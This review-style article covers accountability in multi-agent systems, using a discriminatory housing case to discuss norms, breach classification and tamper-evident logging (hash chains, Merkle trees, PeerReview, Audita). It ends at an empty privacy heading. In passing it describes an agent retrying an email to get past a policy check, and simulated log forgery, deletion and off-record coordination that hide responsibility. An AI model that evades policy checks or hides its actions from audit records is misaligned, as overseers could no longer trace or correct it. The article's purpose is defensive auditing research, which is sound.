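# Accountability for value violations in multi-agent systems: evidence, attribution and reparation

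## Values, violations and accountability

A multi-agent system is a set of computer programs, each working towards a goal, whose actions affect one another. Such a system can treat people unfairly, leak their private data or put them in danger, even when many separate parties contributed to the outcome and none controlled all of it. Research on accountability in multi-agent systems examines how to show that something went wrong, who has to answer for it and who has to repair it. This research is part of computer science but draws heavily on public administration, law and moral philosophy.

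An agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. Many recent agents run on a language model, the technology behind chatbots, while older studies focus on drones, robots and driverless cars. An agent's principal is the person or organisation that it acts for and that others can hold accountable for it. If one firm runs all the agents, it can inspect and correct them as it likes. This is harder when agents of different principals meet in a market or on a road. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026), a preprint, cites a marketplace's own report that 69,000 bots carried out 165 million transactions with no shared trust layer. The transactions totalled 50 million dollars in a digital currency, or about thirty cents each, so the report is better evidence of volume than of high stakes.

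A housing case shows the difficulty. One firm runs a planning agent, P, which organises the letting of some flats. Two other firms run the screening agents, B and C, and every applicant must pass both screenings. P tells B and C to reject applicants from certain postcodes. The postcodes track ethnicity, so the rule in effect screens applicants by ethnic group. B and C each reject a woman from a listed postcode who meets all the other conditions. Either rejection alone would have been enough to deny her the flat, and losing it leaves her 12,000 euros worse off.

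B's firm can point out that C would have rejected the applicant anyway, and C's firm can say the same about B. Both can say that their agents followed P's instruction, and P's firm can reply that its agent never rejected anybody. All of these statements are true, but if they were all accepted as defences, the applicant would bear the loss alone.

### Why a shared system needs explicit mechanisms

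Costantini (2024) argues in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* that certifying agents before deployment is useful but not sufficient, because some agents change their beliefs as they operate, and agents can join or leave an open system at any stage. She adds that when an accident happens, it must be possible to identify the fault and establish accountability.

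In *Trust Management in the Internet of Everything*, a tutorial on networks of people, devices, data and processes, Buhnova (2022) asks what the shared system itself should contain. She starts from the premise that an agent's claim to be trustworthy is no guarantee, because a malicious agent can join by pretending to share a common goal. Once participants can assess one another, Buhnova argues, the system can use their assessments to protect agreed values such as safety, fairness or solidarity. One mechanism is to reward or punish agents according to their trust scores, which sum up how far others should rely on them. Another is to isolate misbehaving agents, which is easy when the others need only ignore bad information but hard when the agent is a car on the same road. Her list also includes "Evidence Collection for Justification and Reparation".

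The paragraph covers less than its heading suggests. In Buhnova's view, evidence should help participants notice unfairness in the system, justify decisions that some agents oppose, and correct misjudgments of trust. It may also expose attacks early. The repair described here is therefore mostly for agents that others have wrongly distrusted. Buhnova mentions victims of harmful acts elsewhere in the tutorial, where the prospect of compensation is one of the factors that affect whether to trust someone at all. Someone in the rejected applicant's position needs more than that.

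Wrongful distrust is still a serious matter in itself. In one of Buhnova's scenarios, a drone requests another drone's digital twin, a software model of how that drone intends to behave, and compares it with the drone's actual behaviour. If the two diverge, the first drone can report the second to an authority, which may lower the second drone's reputation and restrict its operation. But a slightly inaccurate model also produces divergences, so a harmless drone can be penalised. Buhnova therefore wants evidence collected over a long period, so that patterns of conduct can emerge.

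Newcomers have no such history. Existing schemes give them an initial trust score between 0 and 0.5, where 0.5 is neutral. A malicious newcomer that starts near 0.5 can do damage before its score falls, then leave and return under another identity. But if scores start near 0, an honest newcomer may never be able to take part.

Two years later, Kusnirakova and Buhnova (2024) turned the short list into a classification in *Taxonomy of Governance Mechanisms for Trust Management In Smart Dynamic Ecosystems*. Their research group's web page, Lasaris' *Trust Management between Systems*, lists its main branches as the calculation and spread of trust scores, incentives, "reparation and redemption mechanisms", and the collection of evidence. Evidence from before an incident is used to predict attempted misbehaviour, while evidence from after it is used to find the source or decide whether the system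 needs a corrective action. Reparation now has its own branch, which is an advance on 2022, but Kusnirakova and Buhnova say that there is very little understanding of what such mechanisms could look like, and they offer the taxonomy as an initial step. Buhnova, Halasz and colleagues, in a survey of research on trust in software engineering, also list governance mechanisms among the topics that need further work.

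### From a value to a test

A mechanism that protects fairness needs a way to detect unfairness. A value is something the participants have agreed to protect, and they can agree easily when it has a name but no definition. Osman (2025) observes in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* that research on artificial intelligence has usually specified values by labels such as "fairness", without formally defining them. She proposes a hierarchy with abstract values at the top, more concrete ones below, and properties that a program can check at the ends of the branches. Gender equality, for example, might end in a formula for the gender pay gap. The choice of formula matters because different measures of the same value can give conflicting results.

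In the housing case, the property might be that acceptance rates for different ethnic groups should lie within two percentage points of each other among applicants with the same income and rental history. The participants can use this property to test outcomes, but it does not yet specify what any agent should do.

Norms fill this gap. A norm is a rule, derived from a value, about what a given participant must or must not do, such as "a screening agent must not reject an applicant because of her postcode". In the approach Osman describes, a norm is good to the extent that it promotes the value in the resulting states of the world. A norm that looks sensible can fail this demanding standard. Suppose B and C replace postcodes with the applicant's previous school, which tracks ethnicity just as well. They would then comply with the norm, but the gap in acceptance rates would not change.

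The next step is to test for breach, which is a particular agent's failure to follow a norm that applied to it. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper on agents that break rules on purpose, divides the test into two operations. The institution that monitors the norms first works out which ones apply, given the agent's role, its location or an emergency, and resolves any conflicts between them. Then it compares the agent's behaviour with each norm that applies. In the housing case, an investigator could give B the same application with only the postcode changed. If B now accepts it, the postcode caused the earlier rejection.

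Finally, somebody has to hold the duty. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, a survey of what accountability could mean for software agents, describe a proposal by Baldoni and colleagues in which an agent enters an organisation by taking on a role. The agent must know the role's powers before it accepts, and it answers only for goals it has explicitly accepted. It may also state what resources it needs. If it asks for too little and the goal proves impossible, it answers for having declared the goal possible.

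Who holds the duty matters greatly to the rejected applicant. The norm about postcodes binds screening agents, and P does not screen. Unless the participants have also adopted a norm against instructing others to discriminate, P has breached no norm, even though P started the scheme. A list of norms can appear to cover a value fully and still place no duty on some of the agents who contribute to its violation.

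### Keeping score of values

Another line of research starts without norms and keeps a running score for each value. *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems* (Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues, 2019) adopts such a model from earlier work by Cranefield and colleagues. Each value an agent holds has a value state, a number representing how well the value is currently satisfied. Actions raise or lower this number, up to a fixed maximum. It also decays over time, on the assumption that satisfaction wears off when nobody has acted in support of the value for a while.

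An agent's value scores can change because of its own acts or those of other agents. An agent that gives money away raises its own score for generosity. If it values the environment, its score for the environment falls when another agent pollutes. A single act can also raise one score and lower another. For example, a driver who runs a red light to get somebody to hospital gains on helpfulness but loses on respect for the law.

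These models help an agent decide in advance what to do and whom to rely on. Chhogyal and colleagues use values to calculate how much one agent trusts another. Their simplest formula takes the number of values the two agents share for a given task and subtracts the number of the first agent's values that conflict with a value the second holds. With two shared values and one conflict, trust is 2 − 1 = 1. The formula requires each agent's values to be known, so Chhogyal and colleagues assume that a programmer has written them in explicitly.

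A score is a poor record of what went wrong. Suppose the fairness score in the housing case starts at 80 out of 100. The rejections by B and C take off 10 points each, and decay over a quiet week lowers the score by 5 more, to 55. The two agents then handle thirty unremarkable applications properly, at one point each, which raises it to 85. The fairness score is now higher than it was before the applicant lost her flat, although she is still 12,000 euros short.

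The total does not show who changed it, and no one caused the 5-point loss in the quiet week. It also does not show whether the acts that lowered it were forbidden. Most importantly, it lets good treatment of some people offset bad treatment of someone else. A value state also belongs to the agent that holds the value, so the same event can leave two participants with different numbers. These are not criticisms of the model as a guide to choice, but a system meant to repair harm has to record the actor, the act and the person affected for each event, as well as the score.

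### Violation and breach

A value violation is an outcome or act that fails to satisfy an agreed value. A breach is one agent's failure to follow a norm that applied to it. The two often occur together, as they do in the housing case if the norm about postcodes applied to B and C, but either can occur alone.

An agent can breach a norm without violating a value. Slavkovik and colleagues imagine a robot guide dog whose norm is to obey its user. The pedestrian light is green and the user orders the dog forward, but the dog detects a car that is about to run the red light and moves the other way. It disobeys the command but protects the user's safety, which is the reason anyone would want a guide dog.

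For a violation without a breach, take a fictional earthquake that Cranefield and Oren describe. A ground robot is bringing supplies to injured people. It gives way to a rescue robot on a narrow route, at a cost of one hour, and then runs into a hazard that no map shows, at a cost of several more. The condition of the injured worsens badly. The robot could have requested a special survey from the air, but its norm allowed such requests only when its latest map was at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. It did what the norm required and people suffered for it. (Whether somebody is responsible in such cases is a matter of dispute.)

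Establishing a violation requires facts about outcomes, such as acceptance rates, injuries or leaked files, while establishing a breach requires facts about what one agent did, what it knew and which norms applied to it at the time. The applicant might therefore prove beyond doubt that the screening process discriminates without showing anything about B in particular.

### Accountability and its neighbours

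Proof of either kind is of little use to her unless someone has to respond to it. This obligation is usually called accountability, a term with many definitions. Cranefield and Oren mention a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations, which found 113 distinct conceptions of it.

A narrow definition of accountability is the most useful here. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) discusses the institutions of the European Union, where Bovens thought the word had come to mean little more than good government. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

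The accountability relationship typically has three stages: information, debate and judgement. The earthquake story contains all three. A human operator notices the delay and demands an account, and the delivery robot presents its planned path. The operator asks why it did not take the direct route, hears that the rescue robot was in the way, questions the rescue robot, and accepts that the rescue had priority. The operator then asks about the aerial survey, and the robot cites its norm. The operator decides that during earthquakes a map counts as out of date after one hour, and sends a drone with the missing supplies.

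The operator has also told the mapping drones to fly more often and postpone their maintenance, and several break down a few days later. A supervisor questions the operator and learns that the operator never consulted a technician. The operator has gone from forum to actor. Bovens finds the same in political life, where a minister questions civil servants and then answers to parliament. A similar chain would suit the housing case, where B's firm can demand an account from B and a court can demand one from the firm.

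Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include the possibility of consequences. Some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who think consequences must be possible, because otherwise an actor only provides information and commits itself to nothing. He does not require anyone to actually impose a penalty. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman often has no formal power to punish but can still be very effective in securing redress.

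This definition excludes much of what is called accountability among software agents. An agent's trust score can be lowered, or the agent isolated, without anyone asking it to explain its conduct. Both consequences are forms of control, a broader concept that for Bovens includes orders and financial incentives given in advance. They become part of accountability only when something like Buhnova's evidence for justification accompanies them and a forum examines that evidence.

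Responsibility is harder to separate from accountability, partly because the word has two senses. Cranefield and Oren distinguish forward-looking responsibility, the obligation to carry out a task, from backward-looking responsibility, a causal link between an agent's behaviour and a failure. Someone can be responsible in the backward-looking sense without being accountable to anyone. In an example they borrow from the political scientist Melvin Dubnick, a passenger declines the empty seat between two strangers on a bus, and the strangers start talking and eventually marry. The passenger helped to bring about the marriage, but nobody will ever demand an explanation for it.

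Blame requires more than causation. It also depends on factors such as what the agent knew, what it intended and what else it could have done. The rescue robot in the earthquake caused the first hour of delay, but the operator found no fault with the robot after hearing its reasons.

Liability is about the consequences that rules attach to conduct or performance. It need not involve any explanation. For example, a firm can meet its liability by paying a fixed penalty without explaining its conduct.

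Transparency concerns access to information. Bovens regards it as an important precondition of accountability but not as accountability itself, since published information may not be examined by any particular forum. Cranefield and Oren report a similar conclusion by Jonathan Fox, who reviewed the evidence on public institutions and found that neither transparency nor accountability necessarily produces the other. Fox considers an institution accountable in a soft sense if it has to answer questions, while the hard sense also requires a capacity to sanction or compensate. If P's firm published its instructions to B and C on a public website, the applicant would know why she lost the flat, but she would not be compensated.

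These notions suggest an order of work. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes Olsen, for whom accountability involves "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility", applying standards to the conduct and to the reasons given for it, and having the capability to sanction. It should also include compensation, at least where somebody has suffered a loss.

When several actors are involved, a forum faces what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which outsiders struggle to find out who contributed what. He describes four ways to deal with it inside a public organisation. The forum can treat the organisation as a single actor, call the person at the top to answer for everyone below, pick any member to answer for the whole, or judge each individual by his or her own contribution. Bovens considers the last of these morally far more adequate than making one member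 answer for the whole. But the three firms in the housing case, P, B and C, belong to no common organisation and have nobody at the top. A forum that wants to hold all three to account must therefore judge each by its own contribution, which is hard to measure when either rejection would have been enough on its own.

### Three separate decisions about a breach

Finding a breach does not mean that an institution should punish anyone. Slavkovik and colleagues compare two driverless taxis that exceed the same speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, one to arrive sooner and the other while carrying a passenger with a medical emergency. A speed camera would record much the same thing in both cases, but hardly anyone would want the same response. They sort intentional breaches into four kinds and keep unintentional ones separate.

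| Kind of breach | How to recognise it | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | The agent hopes to escape notice, or thinks the gain is worth the penalty | A taxi speeds to save time | Sanction, and a check on the monitoring |
| Justified exception | The agent offers a good reason and expects no sanction | A taxi speeds with a medical emergency on board | Record the breach and waive or reduce the sanction |
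| Civil disobedience | The agent protests openly against the norm and accepts the sanction | Activists post images that a platform bans, to get the ban changed | Sanction, and a record for those who can revise the norm |
| Trolling | The agent breaks the norm openly, gives no reason and seeks the sanction | A rich owner's car always speeds, for show | Sanction, with no say in reform |
| Unintentional violation | The agent has a valid excuse | An agent did not know of the norm | A milder response and better information |

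Slavkovik and colleagues divide the handling of a violation into three stages: monitoring establishes whether a violation occurred, assessment establishes which kind it was, and response applies the policy for that kind. One reason for separating the stages is that they need different inputs. Monitoring needs the norms and the circumstances, whereas assessment needs the agent's reasons, which a camera does not record.

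A second reason concerns the record. The paper separates the norms from the enforcement policy, which determines what sanction follows and when a justification is good enough. The taxi with the sick passenger is therefore recorded as having broken the speed limit, with the sanction waived. An institution that combined the two would probably record no breach. After a hundred such entries, it could not tell whether the speed limit suits emergencies or whether taxi firms are falsely claiming emergencies to avoid fines.

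The institution can waive a sanction only if there is a breach, the agent offers a justification, the justification passes a check, and the policy allows a waiver in such circumstances. The institution must at least check whether the justification is relevant, whether it fits the recorded account of what happened, and whether reliable evidence contradicts it. The institution keeps a case file for every observed event. It assigns each breach to only one category, and if later evidence leads it to change the category, it records the change in the file.

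If an agent's excuse or justification fails the check and the breach shows no signs of protest or trolling, the institution classifies the breach as direct disobedience by default and sanctions it. This is a defensible way to discourage invented excuses, but it also puts honest agents that kept poor records in the same category as dishonest ones.

Under this scheme, B's firm might plead ignorance, saying that B had no way of knowing that the postcodes tracked ethnicity. If the institution accepts this excuse, it classifies B's breach as unintentional. The firm might instead plead that B was bound to follow P's instructions, so two norms conflicted. The institution would then have to decide which norm had priority, and it may well conclude that an instruction from another firm's agent does not outrank a rule against discrimination. The classification determines what happens to B, but not who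 pays the applicant for her loss, which is 12,000 euros in either case.

The scheme has limits, most of which Slavkovik and colleagues acknowledge. They assume a single set of norms, but three firms may well have three different sets. They treat the institution as infallible and leave the right to contest its decisions to future work. They do not cover whistleblowing, although it too can involve breaking a norm to uphold a value. They have not tested the scheme empirically, arguing that they would have learned no more about its weaknesses from a toy system with a narrow domain than from conceptual analysis. That may be right about toy systems, but it remains unknown how often an institution would put a real breach in the right category.

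Much would depend on the case file, which holds logs, sensor readings, witness reports and the agent's own account of what it did. In the housing case, the three firms with something to lose would have written nearly all of it.

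## What makes evidence of a violation trustworthy

Suppose the rejected applicant sues, and B's firm produces a log entry that records her rejection at 10:02 for low income. Her lawyer has little reason to accept it, because somebody at the firm could have typed it the night before the hearing. Or the entry could be genuine, but the one before it, which held P's instruction about postcodes, could be missing. A log can contain authentic entries and still be incomplete, so it helps to consider properties such as authenticity and completeness separately.

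| Property | Question about the record | How it could fail in the housing case |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Who wrote it? | P's firm writes a rejection in B's name |
| Integrity | Has anyone altered it since? | B's firm changes the reason from "postcode" to "income" |
| Order | What came before what? | P's firm makes its instruction appear to follow the rejections |
| Completeness | Is anything missing? | B's firm deletes the instruction it received |
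| Consistency | Has every party seen the same history? | P's firm shows one log to the court and another to its partners |
| Truth | Did things happen as the record describes? | B recorded "low income" from the start, and it was false |

Records are trustworthy evidence if someone who does not trust their keeper can check who wrote them, in what order, and whether any are missing. Cryptography is very useful for checking authorship, integrity, order and consistency, less useful for checking completeness, and almost useless for checking whether the records are true.

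### Why debugging logs fall short

Most logs of agents' behaviour exist to help engineers find bugs. Engineers have no motive to deceive themselves about their own software, so these logs don't need to prevent their keepers from changing them. Du and Chen (2026) point out in *Audita*, a preprint on investigating accidents among robots and software agents, that debugging logs cannot prove the authorship, order or completeness of their entries. If somebody claims damages, every party with money at stake can therefore contest the logs.

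The logs also tend to omit the details needed to settle a dispute. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that records an agent's call to a database but not the query or the data returned, so an investigator knows that something happened but cannot reconstruct it. In another of the paper's examples, an agent tries to send an email, triggers a policy check, changes the content and obtains a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the email that was sent, nobody can tell a clean execution from a retry designed to get round the policy.

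Nian and colleagues grade log protection on a scale from no protection, through logs that only allow additions and logs with linked entries, to signed logs. Only two of the existing approaches they surveyed offered any cryptographic protection or way of detecting tampering.

### Signatures, chains and trees

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps one private and publishes the other. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text, and changing a single character makes the check fail. If B signs its rejection, P's firm cannot forge one in B's name, and B's firm cannot plausibly disown it. But B's firm can discard the record or sign a new one with a false time.

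Hash chains make this harder. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short fingerprint, in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two records with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers the new record together with the previous fingerprint:

h(k) = H( h(k−1) ‖ record k )

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two items end to end. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small working version. The chain starts from a fixed value, and a checking program recomputes every fingerprint and returns the position of the first mismatch. If somebody edits record 40 of 100, fingerprint 40 changes and no longer matches the one stored in record 41. The chain also reveals changes to the order, since swapping two records changes every later fingerprint.

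*VCT* (2026), a preprint on verifiable chatbot transcripts, describes an older method by Schneier and Kelsey that combines hash chains with secret keys that change over time. An intruder who takes over a computer today cannot alter yesterday's entries without detection. This protects an honest record keeper against intruders, but it doesn't address the housing case, where the problem is the record keeper.

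A keeper who controls the whole log can edit record 40 and recompute fingerprints 40 to 100, and the new chain will pass every check. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which proposes a defence against the hijacking of robots, acknowledges that chaining alone does not stop anyone from deleting the complete log or replacing it with a new chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for authorising agents' actions, gives the same warning about administrators who can rewrite the entire table. Both designs therefore store the latest fingerprint somewhere outside the keeper's control, which is called anchoring. The keeper can still rewrite anything recorded since the last anchor. If B's firm anchors its log at midnight, it has almost fourteen hours to rewrite a rejection made at 10:02. *AuthGuard-R* suggests anchoring after every privileged action when the risk is high, and perhaps only once per mission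 in a simulator.

If the keeper anchors one fingerprint for a whole day's records, the applicant would apparently need all the other records, including those of other applicants, to show that her rejection was among them. Merkle trees avoid this. For eight records, the keeper hashes each one to get h1 to h8, then hashes neighbouring pairs, so that h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2) and so on, which leaves four hashes. Pairing again leaves h1234 and h5678, and pairing once more leaves a single hash, the root, which the keeper publishes.

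Suppose the applicant's rejection is record 3. The keeper gives her the record and three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. She then computes:

- h3 = H(record 3)
- h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4)
- h1234 = H(h12 ‖ h34)
- root = H(h1234 ‖ h5678)

If the result equals the published root, her record was in the tree when the keeper published the root. She needed three hashes, one for each level above the tree's eight records (2³ = 8). For a million records she would need about 20, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At a common hash length of 32 bytes, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, and she learns nothing readable about anyone else's application.

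### Records that were never written

An inclusion proof shows that a log contains a particular record, but it cannot show that no records are missing. If B never logs P's instruction, every signature in B's log can still be valid and the published root can still match the log.

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) borrows a long-standing distinction from auditing standards, between occurrence (the recorded events happened) and completeness (every event was recorded). The remedy for incompleteness is a second record, kept by someone else at a point that every relevant action must pass through.

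Zhao describes a hypothetical case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Checking the claim requires the agent's own log, one from the server that issues permissions, and one from the mail gateway. For one email, the server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged delivery to the approved recipient four seconds later. The gateway also computed the attachment's fingerprint independently, and it matched the approved one. For a second email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the server has no record of a permission. If the server's log is complete for the period, this email alone refutes the firm's claim. For a third email, a storage migration had destroyed the server's log for the relevant hour, so nobody can determine whether a person approved it.

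A claim that every email complied takes less evidence to refute than to confirm, which favours the accuser. One authenticated exception refutes it, even if other records are missing, while confirming it requires evidence that the logs captured every email and that each one complied. A firm with patchy records therefore cannot clear itself, although its accuser may still fail to prove a violation.

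The agent, the server and the gateway in this case are separate writers, but they all belong to the same firm, and Zhao specifies that no outsider holds an anchor for the agent's log. The second record therefore protects much less against a dishonest firm than against a faulty agent, a weakness that matters more between firms.

### Witnesses who replay the log

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a design for a network of computers, or nodes, whose owners do not trust each other. Each node keeps its own hash-chained log. When one node sends a message, it attaches a signed statement of its log's current fingerprint, which covers the entry for that message. The receiver logs the message and returns a signed statement of its own. If P and B had followed this procedure, each would hold a signed commitment from the other, so P's firm could not deny sending the instruction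 about postcodes, and B's firm could not deny receiving it.

A dishonest node might keep two logs. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a server that has ten units of storage but lends eight to one client and five to another at the same time, keeping a separate log for each. Either log looks correct on its own. To catch this, clients forward the signed statements they receive to the server's witnesses, a set of other nodes assigned to check it. The witnesses then ask the server for one continuous stretch of log that contains all the fingerprints it signed in those statements. A server with two logs cannot produce this, and its signatures prove that it kept conflicting records.

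A witness then checks the node's conduct by starting a reference copy of its software from a saved state, feeding it the logged inputs and comparing the copy's outputs with the logged outputs. Any discrepancy exposes the node, and anyone can repeat the check. Silence is harder to interpret because a slow network looks much like a refusal to answer. Witnesses therefore only suspect a node that fails to respond, and they drop the suspicion once it answers.

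PeerReview guarantees, under its assumptions, that when a fault affects a correct node, every correct node eventually exposes or permanently suspects at least one faulty node involved. It also guarantees that no correct node ever exposes another correct node. Faults may go unnoticed if a node and all its witnesses are faulty. The number of messages grows with the square of the number of nodes, which limits the full guarantee to networks of hundreds of nodes. Accepting a small chance of missing a fault lets the system grow much larger.

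*Accountability* (Kuesters, Truderung and Vogt, 2010) gives these aims a general form for cryptographic protocols such as voting and auctions. It uses "judge" to mean any procedure that issues verdicts from the evidence. The judge must blame parties who misbehaved whenever the protocol fails to meet its goal, and it must never blame an honest party. Each requirement is of little use alone, because a judge could meet the first by blaming everybody or the second by blaming nobody.

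Kuesters and colleagues also prove that verifiability is a restricted form of accountability. *Automated Analysis of Accountability* explains that verifiability only requires that it be possible to detect that a goal has failed, whereas accountability requires detecting who caused the failure. Published acceptance rates could make the discrimination in the housing case verifiable, but they would not show who caused it.

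PeerReview's commitments between sender and receiver carry over easily to agents built on language models. Replay is harder because it requires software that always gives the same output for the same input, and a language model often does not. Du and Chen obtained exact replays only by fixing the model, its settings and its random seeds, and by running one replay at a time on an otherwise idle server, because processing several requests together changes how the numbers round. For a model that another company hosts, they use repeated runs and a statistical estimate instead.

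Replay also tests only whether a node conforms to the reference software. Haeberlen and colleagues note that a node can defeat the purpose of a protocol while following it exactly. If the reference copy of B screens applicants by their previous school, B will pass every replay even though it discriminates.

### Audita's record and its tests

Du and Chen's system, Audita, builds on PeerReview. Its unit of evidence is a signed message that includes its author, its content, the hashes of the earlier messages it acts on, and the change in the world its author intends. Recipients return signed receipts. At regular intervals, a recorder gathers the messages into a Merkle tree, signs the root and chains it to the previous root.

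The list of earlier messages is the most useful addition. An ordinary log records that P sent an instruction at 10:01 and that B rejected an applicant at 10:02, but an investigator has to infer any connection. In Audita, B's rejection would have to cite P's instruction, and the system refuses commands that cite nothing. Du and Chen treat the citation as an admission by its author. Citations also reveal some deletions, because a surviving message may cite one that nobody can produce.

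Audita sorts the record into certified messages, suspect messages that fail some check, and missing messages that surviving records still refer to. It counts only certified messages as evidence of responsibility and treats missing ones as uncertainty. It reports each party's degree of responsibility, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the range of values compatible with the surviving evidence.

In the housing case, with a complete record, B and C would each have a degree of ½, since either rejection was enough. If C's firm deletes C's rejection, the surviving evidence no longer rules out that B acted alone, so B's range becomes ½ to 1. The lower end, which is the only part the evidence establishes, is still ½. The published root also still covers the deleted message's identifier, which includes the message's author.

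Du and Chen simulated attacks on this record. They measured error as the distance between the reported and true degrees of responsibility.

- Forgery: they inserted fake messages into the full record and into a copy that kept every message's text but had no signatures or seals. The verdict from the full record did not change at all. On the unsigned copy, error rose to 0.365, and the forgeries framed an innocent party in all 450 attempts.
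- Deletion: they removed genuine messages in 450 trials. The reported range widened but always contained the true value, error never exceeded 0.122, and the system flagged every deletion together with its author.
- Communication off the record: they moved 31% of the coordination between agents to channels that the system did not record. This hid 0.157 of the responsibility. In 1,200 trials the audit never assigned anyone too much.

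The forgery result is the least surprising of these. A fake message without a valid signature never enters the evidence, so it cannot affect the verdict, and Du and Chen call the corresponding theorem a "mechanism check". The test does show that the software provides the protection expected from the cryptography, and it measures the danger of trusting plain text. A comparison between Audita and a well-run conventional log with restricted access and backups would have been stronger.

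For the deletion result, Du and Chen assume that the attacker strikes after the recorder has published the root. Someone who controls the recorder can still remove messages before then, which is the same gap that anchoring leaves. Du and Chen propose shorter intervals and several copies of the recorder to reduce this gap.

The loss of 0.157 is probably the most informative figure for real disputes, but it should not be read as a forecast, because Du and Chen chose the 31% and nobody knows how much coordination between commercial agents would escape a record of this kind. In the housing case, a phone call between two managers would be enough to hide where the list of postcodes came from. The audit would then omit P's firm, but it would not blame an innocent party for the missing part.

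The added data and delay look manageable. Audita adds 393 bytes per signed message and stores about 118 kilobytes for a complete incident. In separate tests, Nian and colleagues found that checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. All of Audita's adversarial results come from simulations, although Du and Chen modelled most of the incidents on 42 public records of robot accidents.

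### Which records are enough

Authentic records may not show whether a violation occurred. A rejection letter with a valid signature, for example, might not help the applicant prove that her postcode was the reason. In *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, Han (2026) proposes specifying in advance what evidence would be enough, using a "diagnostic contract" that pairs a definition of a violation with a specification of the records that can establish it. Given the surviving records, the contract classifies a violation as supported if every course of events compatible with them includes it, ruled out if none does, and unknown otherwise.

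A missing record never counts as proof that nothing happened, so removing records can turn a firm verdict into "unknown" but can never reverse it. This is because every course of events that was compatible with all the records is still compatible with those that remain, and more become compatible.

A contract for the norm about postcodes might define a violation as a rejection that B would not have made if the postcode had been different. An investigator would need the exact input B received, the version and settings of its software, its output, and some assurance that B had no other inputs. The investigator could then rerun the decision with another postcode, whereas the letter alone would not be enough to establish whether B had violated the norm.

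Han's experiments show why a good outcome is a poor substitute for such records. In one task, a team of agents weighs reports for two answers, BETA and DELTA. Two independent sources support BETA, each with a weight of two. Two reports support DELTA, each with a weight of three, but both are copies of one news story, and the rules require the team to count copies of the same story only once. Han altered the step that admits reports so that it counted both copies, which put DELTA ahead by six to four. The team still answered BETA, because the agent that combined the reports had the same rule in its own instructions and counted the story once. Anyone who looked only at the answer would have concluded that the rule had worked.

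Of 72 runs in which Han broke the rule for admitting reports, 43 still ended with the right answer. Some of the others failed only because agents ran out of space to finish their answers, and the number rose to 58 when he gave them more. Similarly, in the housing case, B would breach the norm by rejecting an applicant because of her postcode, even if she would have failed the income test anyway.

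Han then tested whether a language model could detect broken rules of four kinds in 288 runs. The model identified 26% of them from the agents' public statements and final actions alone, and 63% with the internal records. But when Han removed the decisive records, so that the right verdict was "unknown", the model still gave a definite verdict in 576 of 768 cases under a general prompt. With a prompt that spelled out the contracts, it did so in 53 of 533.

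That improvement is seriously limited because the model returned usable answers to the improved prompt in only 78% of cases, and the failures were concentrated in cases where a violation had occurred. This part of the study was inconclusive by the criteria Han had registered beforehand. The behaviour also carried over poorly to a workflow that other people had built. Removing irrelevant records should not change a verdict, and the verdict stayed the same in all 287 usable comparisons on Han's own benchmark, but in only 13 of 28 on the other workflow. The model did still answer "unknown" there when the decisive record was removed.

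Han applied the contracts to ordinary logs, 156 published traces of multi-agent systems, and could not establish a violation in any of them. For 147 traces, the verdict was unknown on every count. For the other nine, Han could only rule out one narrow kind of failure. Some of those systems may have broken no rule, but most of the traces did not contain enough information to tell. This is a strong argument for deciding what to record before an incident happens.

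Contracts of this kind do not replace signatures and seals. Han checks whether records contradict one another or belong to a different operation, but a consistent set of forgeries would pass. Zhao partly fills this gap by requiring each claim to include who wrote each record. This matters because a log of B's inputs is much better evidence if someone other than B's firm wrote it.

### A platform's log or a shared ledger

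The simplest option is for the platform on which the agents run to keep the records. Amazon's cloud service, for example, publishes digests that let customers check its logs for alterations. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposal for audit trails of agents that use tools, objects that this arrangement depends on trusting the operator, and that such trust fails when the operator is a party to the dispute. If P's firm also ran the platform in the housing case, the applicant would be asking one of the defendants for the evidence.

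Du and Chen describe two alternatives. In one, a single operator keeps the log but publishes its roots to a public log and periodically anchors them elsewhere. In the other, a group of keepers, such as the operator, the vendors and an insurer, co-sign every root, so that no single party can rewrite the history or show different versions to different people. Two conflicting signed roots are evidence of the recorder's misconduct. This public checking assumes that most keepers are honest.

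A blockchain is a ledger that many computers hold in identical copies and extend by an agreed rule, so the parties need not appoint a trusted group to keep it. In the survey *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that blockchains suit open networks, where agents with different owners share no identity provider, audit mechanism or means of payment. They want to make selected facts, such as permissions and task commitments, checkable across organisations, without moving the agents' reasoning onto the ledger. They also stress that a blockchain cannot determine whether retrieved information is true or a decision is sound.

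Co-signed roots seem sufficient for most disputes among a few known firms. The three firms in the housing case could each sign the day's root, perhaps with a tenants' association as a fourth keeper, since the firms might otherwise agree on a false history. A blockchain becomes more attractive when agents come and go and nobody can name the likely parties to a dispute in advance. In either arrangement, the ledger needs to hold only the roots. Storing whole records on it would barely strengthen the proof, and would considerably increase the harm if they contained personal data.

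### What the records cost in privacy

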